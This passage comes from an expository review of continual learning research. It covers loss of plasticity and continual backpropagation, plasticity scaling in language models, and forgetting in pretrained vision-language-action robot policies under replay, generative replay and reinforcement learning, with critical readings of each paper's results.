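Suppose one unit usually has an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4. Its score will settle at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A second unit has an activation of 2 but outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02, so its score will be 0.06. The second unit is more active, but the algorithm would replace it first because it has less influence on the next layer.

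Setting the new unit's outgoing weights to zero keeps it from disturbing the network's output. It also gives the unit a score of zero, so without the age limit in step 3 the algorithm might immediately replace it again. Replacement is rare. In the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, a rate of 0.00001 replaces about one unit every 200 updates.

This removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, where the final accuracy was 76.13%, and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. The ant kept improving under constant friction, but in that experiment the researchers added L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, because the results were otherwise too sensitive to the settings.

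Dohare and colleagues conclude that only algorithms that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely. Their ImageNet experiment doesn't support the word "only", because L2 regularization, which adds no randomness, allowed the network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. But L2 regularization only partly prevented the decline on the digit tasks, and the ant needed such a strong penalty that it got stuck with a mediocre way of walking.

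Starting again with a fresh network for each ImageNet task would have been nearly as accurate as continual backpropagation, but slower. On the 5,000th task, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. So it preserved something useful from earlier tasks as well as the ability to learn.

Other ways of choosing what to reset may work better. In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Farias and Jozefiak (2025) reset a unit when the evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing. They report better results than competing methods across several problems and types of network.

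### Transformers are harder to fix

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. These networks use attention, which lets each part of the input draw information from other parts. They also usually include layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer.

In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) tested resetting on vision transformers and introduced a method that resets individual weights instead of whole units. The method ranks weights either by size or by size multiplied by gradient; the latter estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. It then gives the lowest-ranked weights new random values or returns them to their starting average, usually zero.

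In small tests on handwritten digits, resetting weights worked better than resetting units when layers had few units or used layer normalization. On the growing CIFAR-100 problem with vision transformers, no method did particularly well until the researchers changed the form of layer normalization. Resetting weights then worked best but did not fully solve the problem. Continual backpropagation also helped, though learning was not always stable. It therefore eliminates loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 in the original 18-layer network but not in the vision transformer.

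The researchers point out that brains also replace connections rather than whole neurons. The mice on the spinning rod gained and lost dendritic spines as they learned, which is at least a loose parallel.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether size solves the problem by training eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of eight languages in turn: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. It then started the cycle again. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

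Larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese as they gained experience with other languages. Eventually every model started to get worse. The researchers fitted a formula for when this begins, where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token tasks and $P$ the number of parameters:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

The exponent is below 1, so doubling the size of a model delays the decline by only about 77%. Some values show how well the formula fits and what it implies for larger models:

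| Parameters | Observed start of decline (tasks) | Formula (tasks) | Formula (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 | 22 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 | 160 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 | 690 billion |
| 1 billion | not tested | 360 | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | not tested | 1,800 | 9 trillion |
| 100 billion | not tested | 16,200 | 81 trillion |

The last row extrapolates to a model more than 300 times larger than any in the experiment, so it is very uncertain. The formula also marks the point at which a model is best at learning Vietnamese, not the point at which it becomes worse than a fresh one. The effects were also small and did not resemble the ant's collapse. At its best, the 314-million-parameter model's error measure was a little over 1.5% below its value after the first cycle.

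The decline also occurred in the three models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it doesn't require sudden changes of task. Its cause is still unclear. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model had the worst loss of plasticity without a similar rise in inactive units after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse. None of the measurements, including two of attention, tracked the decline reliably across models.

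### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, is more optimistic than these results suggest. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to the overview of *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In it, Sutton and Javed, his former student, discuss their plans for Oak Lab, the company they founded. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton had left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

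Dohare, Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that continual backpropagation in its current form does not tackle forgetting. The algorithm scores each unit's usefulness on recent data, so it can replace a unit that matters only for an old task. They suggested a longer-term score that would track which units had been useful before. That might work, but testing it would require returning to old tasks, and their ImageNet stream rarely repeats one.

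The ant experiment is the best evidence for Sutton's position. Under constant friction, the ant learned to walk well with standard training and then stopped walking well. Combining continual backpropagation with L2 regularization prevented that loss. But the ant practised the same task throughout, so the experiment shows little about skills that go unused for a long time.

Sutton's broader plan may help. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which every part learns continually and each weight has its own learned step size. Weights that hold old skills could in principle end up with very small step sizes, which would protect those skills much as EWC does. OaK is still a design, and this benefit has not been demonstrated.

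Sutton and Javed base their case for continual learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, especially because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore model it only roughly, with approximations that fit the part of the world it is currently in. When the agent moves on or the world changes, the approximations must change too. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they can relearn how over two or three years by watching their feet.

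The podcast's hosts objected that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to correct the simulator whenever it differs from the road, so people are doing part of the learning. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator from experience and correct it. His point about cost is fair, but it doesn't show that simulation fails when a company can afford the engineers.

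One small experiment in the 2024 paper approximates a big world. A network with five hidden units had to imitate one with 100 while the inputs slowly changed. It could never match the larger network everywhere, so it had to keep adjusting to the current inputs. The researchers tried six common activation functions, and with all of them the error eventually rose after a good start. This supports the idea that a limited learner needs to keep learning, and shows that networks trained in the ordinary way get worse at it. However, the researchers chose a world too big for the learner, and a robot that only ever loads one dishwasher may face a world small enough to handle with fixed weights.

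The hypothesis also suggests that forgetting can't be eliminated entirely. If the world is always too big for the agent, the agent can't keep everything it learns, and adapting to one part of the world will sometimes mean losing detail about another. At best, it could forget only what it is least likely to need.

### Models that receive few updates

Most pretrained models go through one long phase of training and then only a few more. Dohare and colleagues don't expect continual backpropagation to help much in such cases, because networks lose the ability to learn gradually, over many tasks. On CIFAR-100, networks still benefited from earlier learning through the first eight groups of classes.

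But counting only the updates after pretraining leaves out pretraining itself, which can be long enough to impair later learning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained in the same way to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard tests.

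Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge treat this as loss of plasticity, and their formula predicts that a model of this size would start to decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. If so, the lower scores could come partly from damage to what the model had already learned, which would be closer to forgetting than to loss of plasticity. The final score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Springer and colleagues found no consistent effect in models with 7 billion parameters after 2 trillion tokens, which also fits the formula.

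Stronger weight decay during pretraining may be a simple precaution against this loss of learning ability. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and Han and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) that increasing it made language models easier to adapt later, even though it could make them slightly worse at predicting text at the end of pretraining. The Kempner Institute points out in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* that nearly all pretrained models get further training, so the lowest error at the end of pretraining isn't necessarily the best goal.

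Loss of plasticity is therefore probably a minor concern for a large model that learns ten or twenty new tasks, unless its pretraining was unusually long for its size. An experiment that short is also unlikely to detect the problem, because a robot policy could learn its tenth task as easily as its first and still struggle with its thousandth. Good results on ten tasks are thus weak evidence of scalability. Replay makes this harder to judge, because a large store of old examples can hide the effect of new data. Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter most for systems that store little or nothing.

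## Pretrained robot policies that replay old examples

Most of the networks described so far were small and began with random weights. Robot policies now often start from a model with billions of parameters that has already been trained on images, text and recordings of other robots. Huihan Liu and colleagues found that these policies forget very little over ten tasks if they keep training on a sample of the old data (*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, March 2026).

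### What a vision-language-action model consists of

A VLA model has three main parts. A vision encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction, such as "turn on the stove". An action head takes the result and the robot's current joint positions, and produces the next few movements, called an action chunk. The vision encoder and language model usually come from a model trained on images and text from the internet. Developers then train the whole system to imitate recorded robot demonstrations before adapting it to particular tasks.

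Huihan Liu and colleagues tested two VLA models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, each with about 3 billion parameters. Both produce actions by flow matching. In training, the correct action $a$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a, \qquad L = \left\| v_\theta(z_t, t, o, \ell) - (a - \epsilon) \right\|^2$$

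Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the action), $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ is the instruction and $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Suppose the gripper should move 10 cm and the noise happens to be 2 cm. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is 4 cm, and the right prediction is 8 cm. To choose an action, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predictions until $t = 1$. This method doesn't seem to affect forgetting much, since Pi0 scored about the same on one set of tasks when the researchers retrained it to predict actions directly.

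The two models differ in which weights change during continual learning. In GR00T, only the action head does. In Pi0, the whole vision encoder changes, while the language model and action head learn through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

$A$ is tall and thin, and $B$ is short and wide. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 4.2 million.

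### Forty tasks in a simulator

Most of the 2026 experiments use four suites of ten tasks from LIBERO, with 50 demonstrations per task:

| Suite | What changes between tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the bowl starts | Move the bowl from the stove to the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object to pick up | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | The goal, in a single kitchen scene | Open the middle drawer |
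| LIBERO-10 | Scenes, objects and goals, in longer tasks | Put a mug in the microwave and close it |

In 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues, protecting small policies against forgetting made them worse at learning new tasks. Ordinary supervised pretraining on 90 tasks from a collection of 100 could also make a policy worse at learning the other ten, known as LIBERO-10, in sequence.

### Practising with 1,000 stored samples

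Huihan Liu and colleagues trained each model on the ten tasks of one suite in order. After each task they stored 1,000 random samples, each a single time step with its correct action. This is roughly 20% of a task's data. From the second task on, half of the training data came from the new task and half from the stored samples. They compared the VLA models with three small policies that learned almost everything from scratch. Averaged over the four suites, the results were:

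| Model | Parameters | Success rate | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 3 billion | 0.768 | −0.016 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| Small diffusion policy | 26 million | 0.696 | 0.127 |
| Small transformer | 15 million | 0.585 | 0.245 |
| Small vision transformer | 15 million | 0.508 | 0.193 |

The success rates must be scores from just after each task was learned, because they stay high even in runs where nearly all the old skills disappear. Subtracting NBT from them gives a rough average success rate on old tasks at later checkpoints, which is about 0.89 for GR00T, 0.78 for Pi0 and 0.34 for the small transformer. The VLA models therefore learned more and kept more of what they learned.

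Pi0's negative average comes mostly from LIBERO-10, where its NBT was −0.068. Later training improved its performance on old tasks there, but it had first reached only 0.563 on them, so replay may just have completed unfinished training. GR00T, which had first reached 0.820 on the same tasks, became somewhat worse at them.

The "surprising" resistance to forgetting in the paper's title depends on replay. On LIBERO-Object, Pi0's NBT was 0.696 with sequential fine-tuning, 0.608 with EWC and −0.007 with replay. GR00T's scores were 0.752, 0.766 and 0.004, respectively. EWC also cut GR00T's success on new tasks from 0.964 to 0.826 without reducing forgetting.

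GR00T's results also show that freezing the vision and language parts doesn't prevent forgetting. Only its action head changed, yet it lost most of its old skills.

### What happens with smaller buffers

The team repeated the experiment with 100 samples per task (about 2% of the data) and with 10 (about 0.2%). The next table leaves out LIBERO-10 and gives the average NBT on the other three suites, with the rough later success rate in brackets:

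| Model | 1,000 samples | 100 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.00 (0.84) | 0.12 (0.72) | 0.58 (0.26) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.02 (0.94) | 0.18 (0.76) | 0.75 (0.20) |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.10 (0.67) | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.06) |
| Small transformer | 0.26 (0.39) | 0.46 (0.21) | 0.71 (0.02) |

The advantage of the VLA models is clearest when only 100 samples are stored, fewer than the roughly 130 time steps in a single LIBERO-Goal demonstration. At 10 samples, GR00T's NBT is slightly worse than the small transformer's, but only because GR00T performed better before forgetting, so its performance had further to drop.

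Huihan Liu and colleagues write that replay often achieves zero forgetting even with a small store, such as 2%, but their figures don't support "often". At 2%, only Pi0 on LIBERO-Object came close to zero, with an NBT of 0.043. On LIBERO-10, GR00T's NBT was 0.525, which leaves a later success rate of about a third. GR00T still did much better than the small transformer, which kept almost nothing there.

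Three of the four models in the table forgot most on LIBERO-Goal with 100 samples. This fits Hiratani's model, in which familiar inputs that require new outputs cause the most forgetting. The kitchen looks the same in every LIBERO-Goal task, so the robot can only determine the right actions from the instruction.

### Following the wrong instruction

In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot with 100 stored samples per task fails. They taught the model QwenVLA to put a bowl on the stove, and it succeeded in 43 of 50 trials in one training run and 39 of 50 in another. They then taught it to put the bowl on a cabinet while replaying samples of the stove task. Afterwards, when told to put the bowl on the stove, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 of 50 trials in one run and 49 of 50 in the other.

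So the robot could still handle the bowl but had stopped telling the two instructions apart. Chen and colleagues call this instruction takeover. It also happened with a real robot arm, which carried an orange towards a recently learned bowl instead of the cutting board in 12 of 20 trials.

Replaying the same samples more often didn't fix it. The training error depends only on the combinations of image and instruction in the data, so two policies that agree on all of those have the same error, even if one goes to the cabinet whenever the image is slightly different. After the cabinet task, QwenVLA's predictions had changed 22 times as much on unstored frames as on stored ones in one run, and 68 times as much in the other.

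One remedy is to save a copy of the policy before each new task. During training, the saved copy receives images from the new task paired with old instructions and predicts which actions to take. The new policy is trained to match those predictions as well as to learn from the new and stored demonstrations. This requires no old data beyond the stored demonstrations, but any mistakes in the saved copy become part of the training target.

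The method improved final success for all three VLA models they tested, averaged over LIBERO-Goal, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial:

| Model | Replay alone | Replay with saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| QwenVLA | 52.7% | 71.5% |
| Pi0.5 | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 72.5% | 92.6% |

The saved copy made each QwenVLA training step take about 70% longer. It also can't replace stored data. Without replay, it raised QwenVLA's final success rate on LIBERO-Goal only from 8.8% to 21.6%.

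EWC did better here than in the March experiments. When Chen and colleagues added it to replay, QwenVLA's average rose from 52.7% to 65.9%, higher than with any other method they tried except their own. EWC by itself seems to be of little use to these models, but it seems to help when they also replay a small store of old examples.

### Does pretraining explain the result?

Pi0 and the small transformer differ in size, design and training as well as in pretraining, so a comparison between them can't isolate its effect. Huihan Liu and colleagues therefore trained three versions of Pi0 with the same architecture. One started with its full pretraining, one with only the pretrained vision-language model, and one from random weights. With 1,000 samples per task, their averages on the three shorter suites were:

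| Starting point | Success rate | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and robot data | 0.863 | −0.032 |
| Images and text only | 0.899 | 0.016 |
| Random weights | 0.655 | −0.039 |

All three forgot almost nothing, so with a large buffer, pretraining mainly helps with learning the tasks well. Robot data gave no visible added benefit, since the version without it learned slightly better.

The gap in forgetting between the pretrained and unpretrained versions widens as the buffer stores fewer samples. With 10 samples on LIBERO-Object, all three versions forgot a lot, but the one with robot pretraining forgot less and could still partly perform a few old tasks.

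The results with 100 samples in *Beyond Expert Replay* support the same conclusion. Across suites, NBT ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 for QwenVLA, which had no robot pretraining, and from 0.10 to 0.17 for Pi0.5, which had it. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is only supporting evidence.

Larger models also seem to forget less. Among versions of Pi0 trained from scratch, NBT fell from 0.110 in the smallest, with under 20 million parameters, to −0.052 in the largest, with about 650 million. But the researchers give no success rates for this comparison, so some of the larger models may have forgotten little because they had learned little.

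Pretraining probably helps policies retain old skills when stored data are scarce. But it is a poor explanation for the near-zero forgetting at 1,000 samples, because a large network without pretraining also achieved this with replay.

### Skills that come back quickly

A policy that fails at an old task may still hold much of the knowledge the task requires. To test this, Huihan Liu and colleagues swapped parts between checkpoints of Pi0 models that stored only 10 samples per task for replay. They combined the vision-language part from after a later task with the action head from before it, and vice versa. On the earlier task, both combinations did worse than the earlier checkpoint but better than the later one. In all four suites, using the later vision-language part hurt performance more than using the later action head. Some of the drop may have come from joining parts that had not trained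 together rather than from lost knowledge.

The researchers then retrained the model on the earlier task, starting with the later vision-language part, and counted the steps it needed to get back to its earlier peak. As a share of the steps it had needed the first time, these were:

| Suite | Pi0 | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 7% | 136% |
| LIBERO-Object | 7% | 180% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 6% | 33% |
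| LIBERO-10 | 11% | 187% |

Pi0 relearned far faster than it had learned, while the small transformer usually took longer the second time.

Much of the quick relearning in the 1989 arithmetic experiments probably came from general skill. The Pi0 comparison controls for this better. Pi0 had already practised all the earlier tasks when it first learned a new one, so its general experience with the simulator was mostly the same then as when it relearned the task. Practice on one further task is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference in speed, though it might explain part of it, especially early in a sequence.

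Still, only one new task came between learning and relearning, so the test can't show how much would survive nine new tasks. The retraining also used the original task's full set of demonstrations. A robot's owner who had kept them all could have replayed them while training on the new task and avoided most of the forgetting.

### Is storage the problem?

Old data from ten tasks takes up little space, although researchers often cite storage as a reason to use alternatives to replay. According to Chen and colleagues, 9,000 frames from nine earlier tasks take up about 2.7 gigabytes. At that rate, a thousand tasks would need about 300 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

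A more serious limit is that each old task gets less practice as the number of tasks grows. In the March experiments, Pi0 trained on 40,000 old samples per new task, or about 4,400 for each of nine earlier tasks. With 999 earlier tasks, each would get about 40. Either training would have to take longer with every new task, or the policy would have to retain skills with very little practice. Nobody has shown that the ten-task results carry over to a thousand tasks.

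### LifeLongVLA: a fast adapter and a slow one

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, tried to get more out of 50 stored samples per task. Their system, LifeLongVLA, freezes the main model and adds two LoRA adapters. The fast adapter learns only from the new task. The slow one has a lower learning rate and learns only from stored samples, using both their correct actions and the predictions of a saved copy of the previous policy. A gate then mixes the two corrections according to the scene and instruction:

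$$W = W_0 + \gamma\left[(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{fast}} + \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{slow}}\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The gate sets $\alpha$ between 0, which uses only the fast adapter, and 1, which uses only the slow one. Nobody has to tell the robot which task it faces.

LifeLongVLA's design only partly resembles the theory that a fast-learning hippocampus trains a slow-learning neocortex. Its slow adapter learns mostly from the stored samples, and the fast adapter influences it only through the saved copy.

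To save space, the system stores the frozen model's processed version of each image and instruction instead of the originals. On ten LIBERO tasks learned in sequence, final success rates were:

| Method | Final success |
|---|---|
| Joint training | 89.6% |
| LifeLongVLA | 83.2% |
| Ordinary replay | 70.2% |
| Info-VLA | 28.6% |
| AtomicVLA | 28.6% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 7.8% |

Info-VLA is designed to preserve the links between images, language and actions, while AtomicVLA assigns different skills to different expert modules. Both did far worse than ordinary replay.

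Much of LifeLongVLA's lead over replay comes from a single task, on which replay ended at 0% and LifeLongVLA at 56%. Without it, the averages would be 86% and 78%. The experiment used only one task order, and a different order might have changed which task failed. Joint training wasn't a true upper limit, since it reached only 42% on the third task, where LifeLongVLA finished at 84%.

The team also tested simpler versions of the system. One with a single adapter and the original data reached a success rate of 81.8%, almost as good as the full system, although it forgot more. Replacing the original data with the compact store lowered the rate to 74.6%, and adding the second adapter raised it to 83.2%. The second adapter therefore more than made up for the loss caused by the compact store.

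He and colleagues also report success rates above 80% on each of five tasks with a real robot arm. They recommend longer and more varied task sequences, several task orders, and instructions phrased the way people talk.

### RIFAR: generating old examples

Instead of storing whole demonstrations, a robot could store their beginnings and imagine the rest. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFAR*, do this with a world-action model, which predicts both the robot's next actions and what its cameras will see afterwards. Their method works as follows:

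1. For each old task, keep the images and joint positions from the first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations, or 320 time steps in total.
2. Before learning a new task, let the model continue from these beginnings. It feeds its own predicted images back in as input until it has produced a whole demonstration.
3. Give a second network the first and last image of each short stretch, and have it estimate the actions in between. Reject the demonstration if the estimates differ too much from the generated actions.
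4. Train for 500 steps on the new task and the ten most reliable generated demonstrations of each old task.
5. Find the reliable demonstrations on which the policy's actions have changed most since before step 4. Train for another 300 steps with ten of these per old task.

Step 3 is necessary because a generated video can look right while its actions are wrong. The generated actions succeeded in the simulator for 44.0% of the unfiltered demonstrations, compared with 76.9% of those that passed the check. Almost a quarter of the accepted demonstrations therefore still taught the policy actions that didn't work.

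The robot first learned six tasks together and then four more in sequence, which is an easier test than ten in a row. The scores below average the success rate on each task, or starting group of tasks, from the time of learning to the end:

| Method | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 40.0 | 55.1 | 44.3 |
| EWC | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.1 |
| PackNet | 31.8 | 56.0 | 37.4 |
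| REGEN | 67.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| RIFAR | 91.0 | 97.8 | 88.6 |
| Replay of 3 demonstrations | 85.7 | 93.4 | 83.1 |
| Replay of 10 demonstrations | 90.7 | 97.5 | 90.8 |
| Replay of 50 demonstrations | 91.8 | 99.4 | 90.2 |

PackNet reserves some of the weights for each task. REGEN generates examples of old tasks, but it usually starts from a scene in the new task, which may lack objects the old task needs. RIFAR clearly improves on REGEN.

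RIFAR performs about as well as replaying ten real demonstrations, while storing about a quarter as many time steps. Replaying three demonstrations takes about as much storage as RIFAR and gives lower scores, but three whole demonstrations are a rather unvaried sample. Huihan Liu and colleagues drew individual time steps at random from a task's data, and Lin and colleagues didn't test RIFAR against 320 real time steps chosen that way. That test would show more clearly whether generating examples is worth the extra computation.

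Replaying 50 real demonstrations also did slightly better than RIFAR on a physical arm, scoring 59.8 to RIFAR's 57.8 over three tasks. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), which also trains on generated examples, treats replay of real demonstrations as an upper bound.

Generated examples may also get worse as tasks accumulate, because the model generating them keeps changing. The researchers made 40 attempts per old task at each stage. On LIBERO-Object, 82% of the attempts yielded a reliable demonstration at the first new task, but only 28% at the fourth. For some old tasks, only two or three of the 40 were usable, so the system repeated them to fill the ten places. Scores stayed high anyway, perhaps because the LIBERO-Object tasks are so alike that a few examples are enough. A longer or more varied sequence would be a harder test,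 since the model could forget how to generate examples of a task it most needs to practise.

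## Pretrained robot policies trained in sequence by reinforcement learning

A robot that learns by imitation needs demonstrations, and the pretrained policies trained this way forgot most of their old skills unless their training still included some of the old data. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations of the new task, only a signal for success or failure. Policies trained this way once seemed to forget just as much, but some experiments since 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning protects old skills in large pretrained models.

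### Twenty tasks for a small network

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, including hammering a nail, closing a faucet and unplugging a peg, and then on the same ten again. The policy was a small network that started from random weights and had a million time steps to learn each task. It had a separate set of outputs for each task, and a new set when a task was repeated.

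They measured forward transfer by comparing learning curves. Let $\text{AUC}$ be the average success rate over the whole period of training on a task, and $\text{AUC}^b$ the same average for a network that learns only that task:

$$\text{FT} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}^b}{1 - \text{AUC}^b}$$

If the fresh network averages 0.5 and the experienced one 0.6, forward transfer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These are some of the results:

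| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Keeping all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| Joint training | 0.65 | – | – |

A network that could do only the last of the 20 tasks would get a final success of 0.05. EWC and three similar penalties nearly eliminated forgetting, but made the network learn new tasks more slowly than one trained from scratch. PackNet, which reserves some weights for each task, did best, though it needs the number of tasks in advance. Replay did very badly here, even with all the old data. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect the cause was the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward, which had to keep fitting every old task as well as the new one.

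Even the best forward transfer was weak. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that a network able to draw on the most helpful earlier task each time should reach 0.46. When the ten tasks were repeated, fine-tuning's forward transfer fell from 0.32 to 0.08. This may be partly because the algorithm emptied its store of experience at each task switch and started exploring at random again.

The exact scores are hard to compare with those in later work. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) reports that a later version of the tasks fixed faults in the original reward functions.

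### Plain fine-tuning with a pretrained model

Five years later, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting with plain sequential fine-tuning. Their main policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on a few demonstrations so that it sometimes succeeded, then let it practise five LIBERO tasks in turn, with up to 10,240 attempts at each. It was rewarded only for completing the task and had no access to old tasks or data.

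They compared this with seven alternatives, including joint training. The table gives success rates in percent for some of them on three LIBERO suites, and the average on tasks that the policy never practised:

| Method | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 | Unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 | 51.5 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 56.4 |
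| Separate adapter for each task | 79.6 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 51.5 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 53.0 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 | 54.8 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 | 54.7 |

Sequential fine-tuning lost 0.3 points on old tasks in the Spatial suite and 1.0 in Object, and gained 2.4 in LIBERO-10. (Hu and colleagues call this measure NBT, but it uses only the final checkpoint, so it is BWT with the sign reversed.) Sequential fine-tuning led the best method that protects against forgetting by a point or less in each suite, over only three training runs, so it is safer to conclude that it was as good than that it was better. But the other methods needed extra storage or mechanisms. Joint training stayed slightly ahead until doubling the training on the weakest task closed the gap.

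The result held in three other task orders, and when every task had a different camera position, lighting or robot position. It also held for two other VLA models in other simulators, where performance on old tasks never fell by more than 1.6 points. One of these, Pi0 in simulated kitchens, finished at only 29.5%, so it had less to forget. In a run of 30 tasks from the three LIBERO suites, the policy again kept most of what it had learned. All these policies were tested only at the ends of tasks, so the tests could have missed a temporary drop like the one Pusch and colleagues found in simpler reinforcement-learning problems.

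### Removing one ingredient at a time

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to combining a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning from the policy's own attempts, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They removed each in turn on the Spatial suite. The second column below, which their results don't include, follows from the next two because with five tasks the average score just after learning equals the final score plus four fifths of the forgetting.

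| Version | Just after learning | Final | Forgetting | Unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 81 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 93 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network (12 million parameters) | 22 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| No LoRA | 40 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

Policies trained by imitation learned each task best but then forgot nearly all of what they had learned. The small network started at 66.8% and fell to a few percent on later tasks before it trained on them, so its mild forgetting score understates the loss. A policy that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so losing its initial abilities also stopped the network from learning.

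As in the replay experiments with Pi0, LoRA adds a small correction $AB$ to frozen weights $W_0$. With a rank of 1, $B$ is a single row and $A$ a single column. For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes

$$Wx = W_0x + A(Bx)$$

where $Bx$ is just one number. If $B$ is (1, −1), the input (3, 3) gives 0 and the output stays as it was. The input (3, 1) gives 2, so the output moves by twice $A$. The correction can therefore respond to only one feature of the input and push the output in only one direction. Hu and colleagues used a rank of 32, which allows 32 of each. This leaves many inputs alone, but nothing guarantees that the inputs of old tasks are among them.

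The small number of directions doesn't seem to explain LoRA's smaller loss, though. At rank 512, LoRA changed the weights in about as many independent directions per layer as full fine-tuning did (303 against 325), yet it lost only 0.6 points, while full fine-tuning lost 40.9. Hu and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning spread its changes much less evenly across layers. Its changes were also about ten times as large in total, which seems a simpler explanation.

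The learning rate may partly explain that. The version without LoRA kept the same learning rate, 0.00002. Two other 2026 publications, one on robots and one on question answering, report little forgetting from reinforcement learning that changes all the weights, both with a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth as large. LoRA may therefore be convenient for keeping changes small, but not necessary.

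For the effect of size, Hu and colleagues offer a geometric argument. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so an update for a new task should mostly miss the directions that old abilities depend on. They checked this with the Fisher information, the measure of importance that EWC uses:

$$E_F(g) = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}$$

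Here $g_d$ is the new task's gradient for weight $d$, and $f_d$ is that weight's importance to the pretraining tasks. The result was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, which fits the argument. But each model's importances were divided by its largest, so a single extremely important weight could make a model's score look low. The large model also had far more pretraining, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

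### Learning from one's own actions

Reinforcement learning may forget less because of where its training examples come from. In imitation, someone else supplies the action $a^*$ for a situation $s$, and training makes that action more likely however unlikely the policy $\pi$ thought it was. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the policy picks an action $a$ itself, and training makes it more or less likely depending on how well it worked:

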